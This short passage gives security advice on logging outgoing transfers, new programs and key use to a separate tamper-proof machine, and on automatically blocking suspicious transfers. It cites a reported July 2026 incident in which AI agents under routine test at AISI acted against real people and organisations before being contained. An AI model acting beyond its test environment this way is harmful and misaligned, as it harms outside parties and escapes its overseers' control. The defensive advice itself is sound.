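Logs help a company notice attacks that no scanner recognises. The company should record outgoing data transfers, new programs and each use of a key, and send the records to a separate machine where an intruder can't alter them. On 28 July 2026, AISI detected unusual transfers leaving its research systems during a routine test of AI agents. It found that some of the agents had acted against real people and organisations, and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. By then the agents had been acting for some time, so a company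 should block suspicious transfers automatically wherever a false alarm would do little harm.
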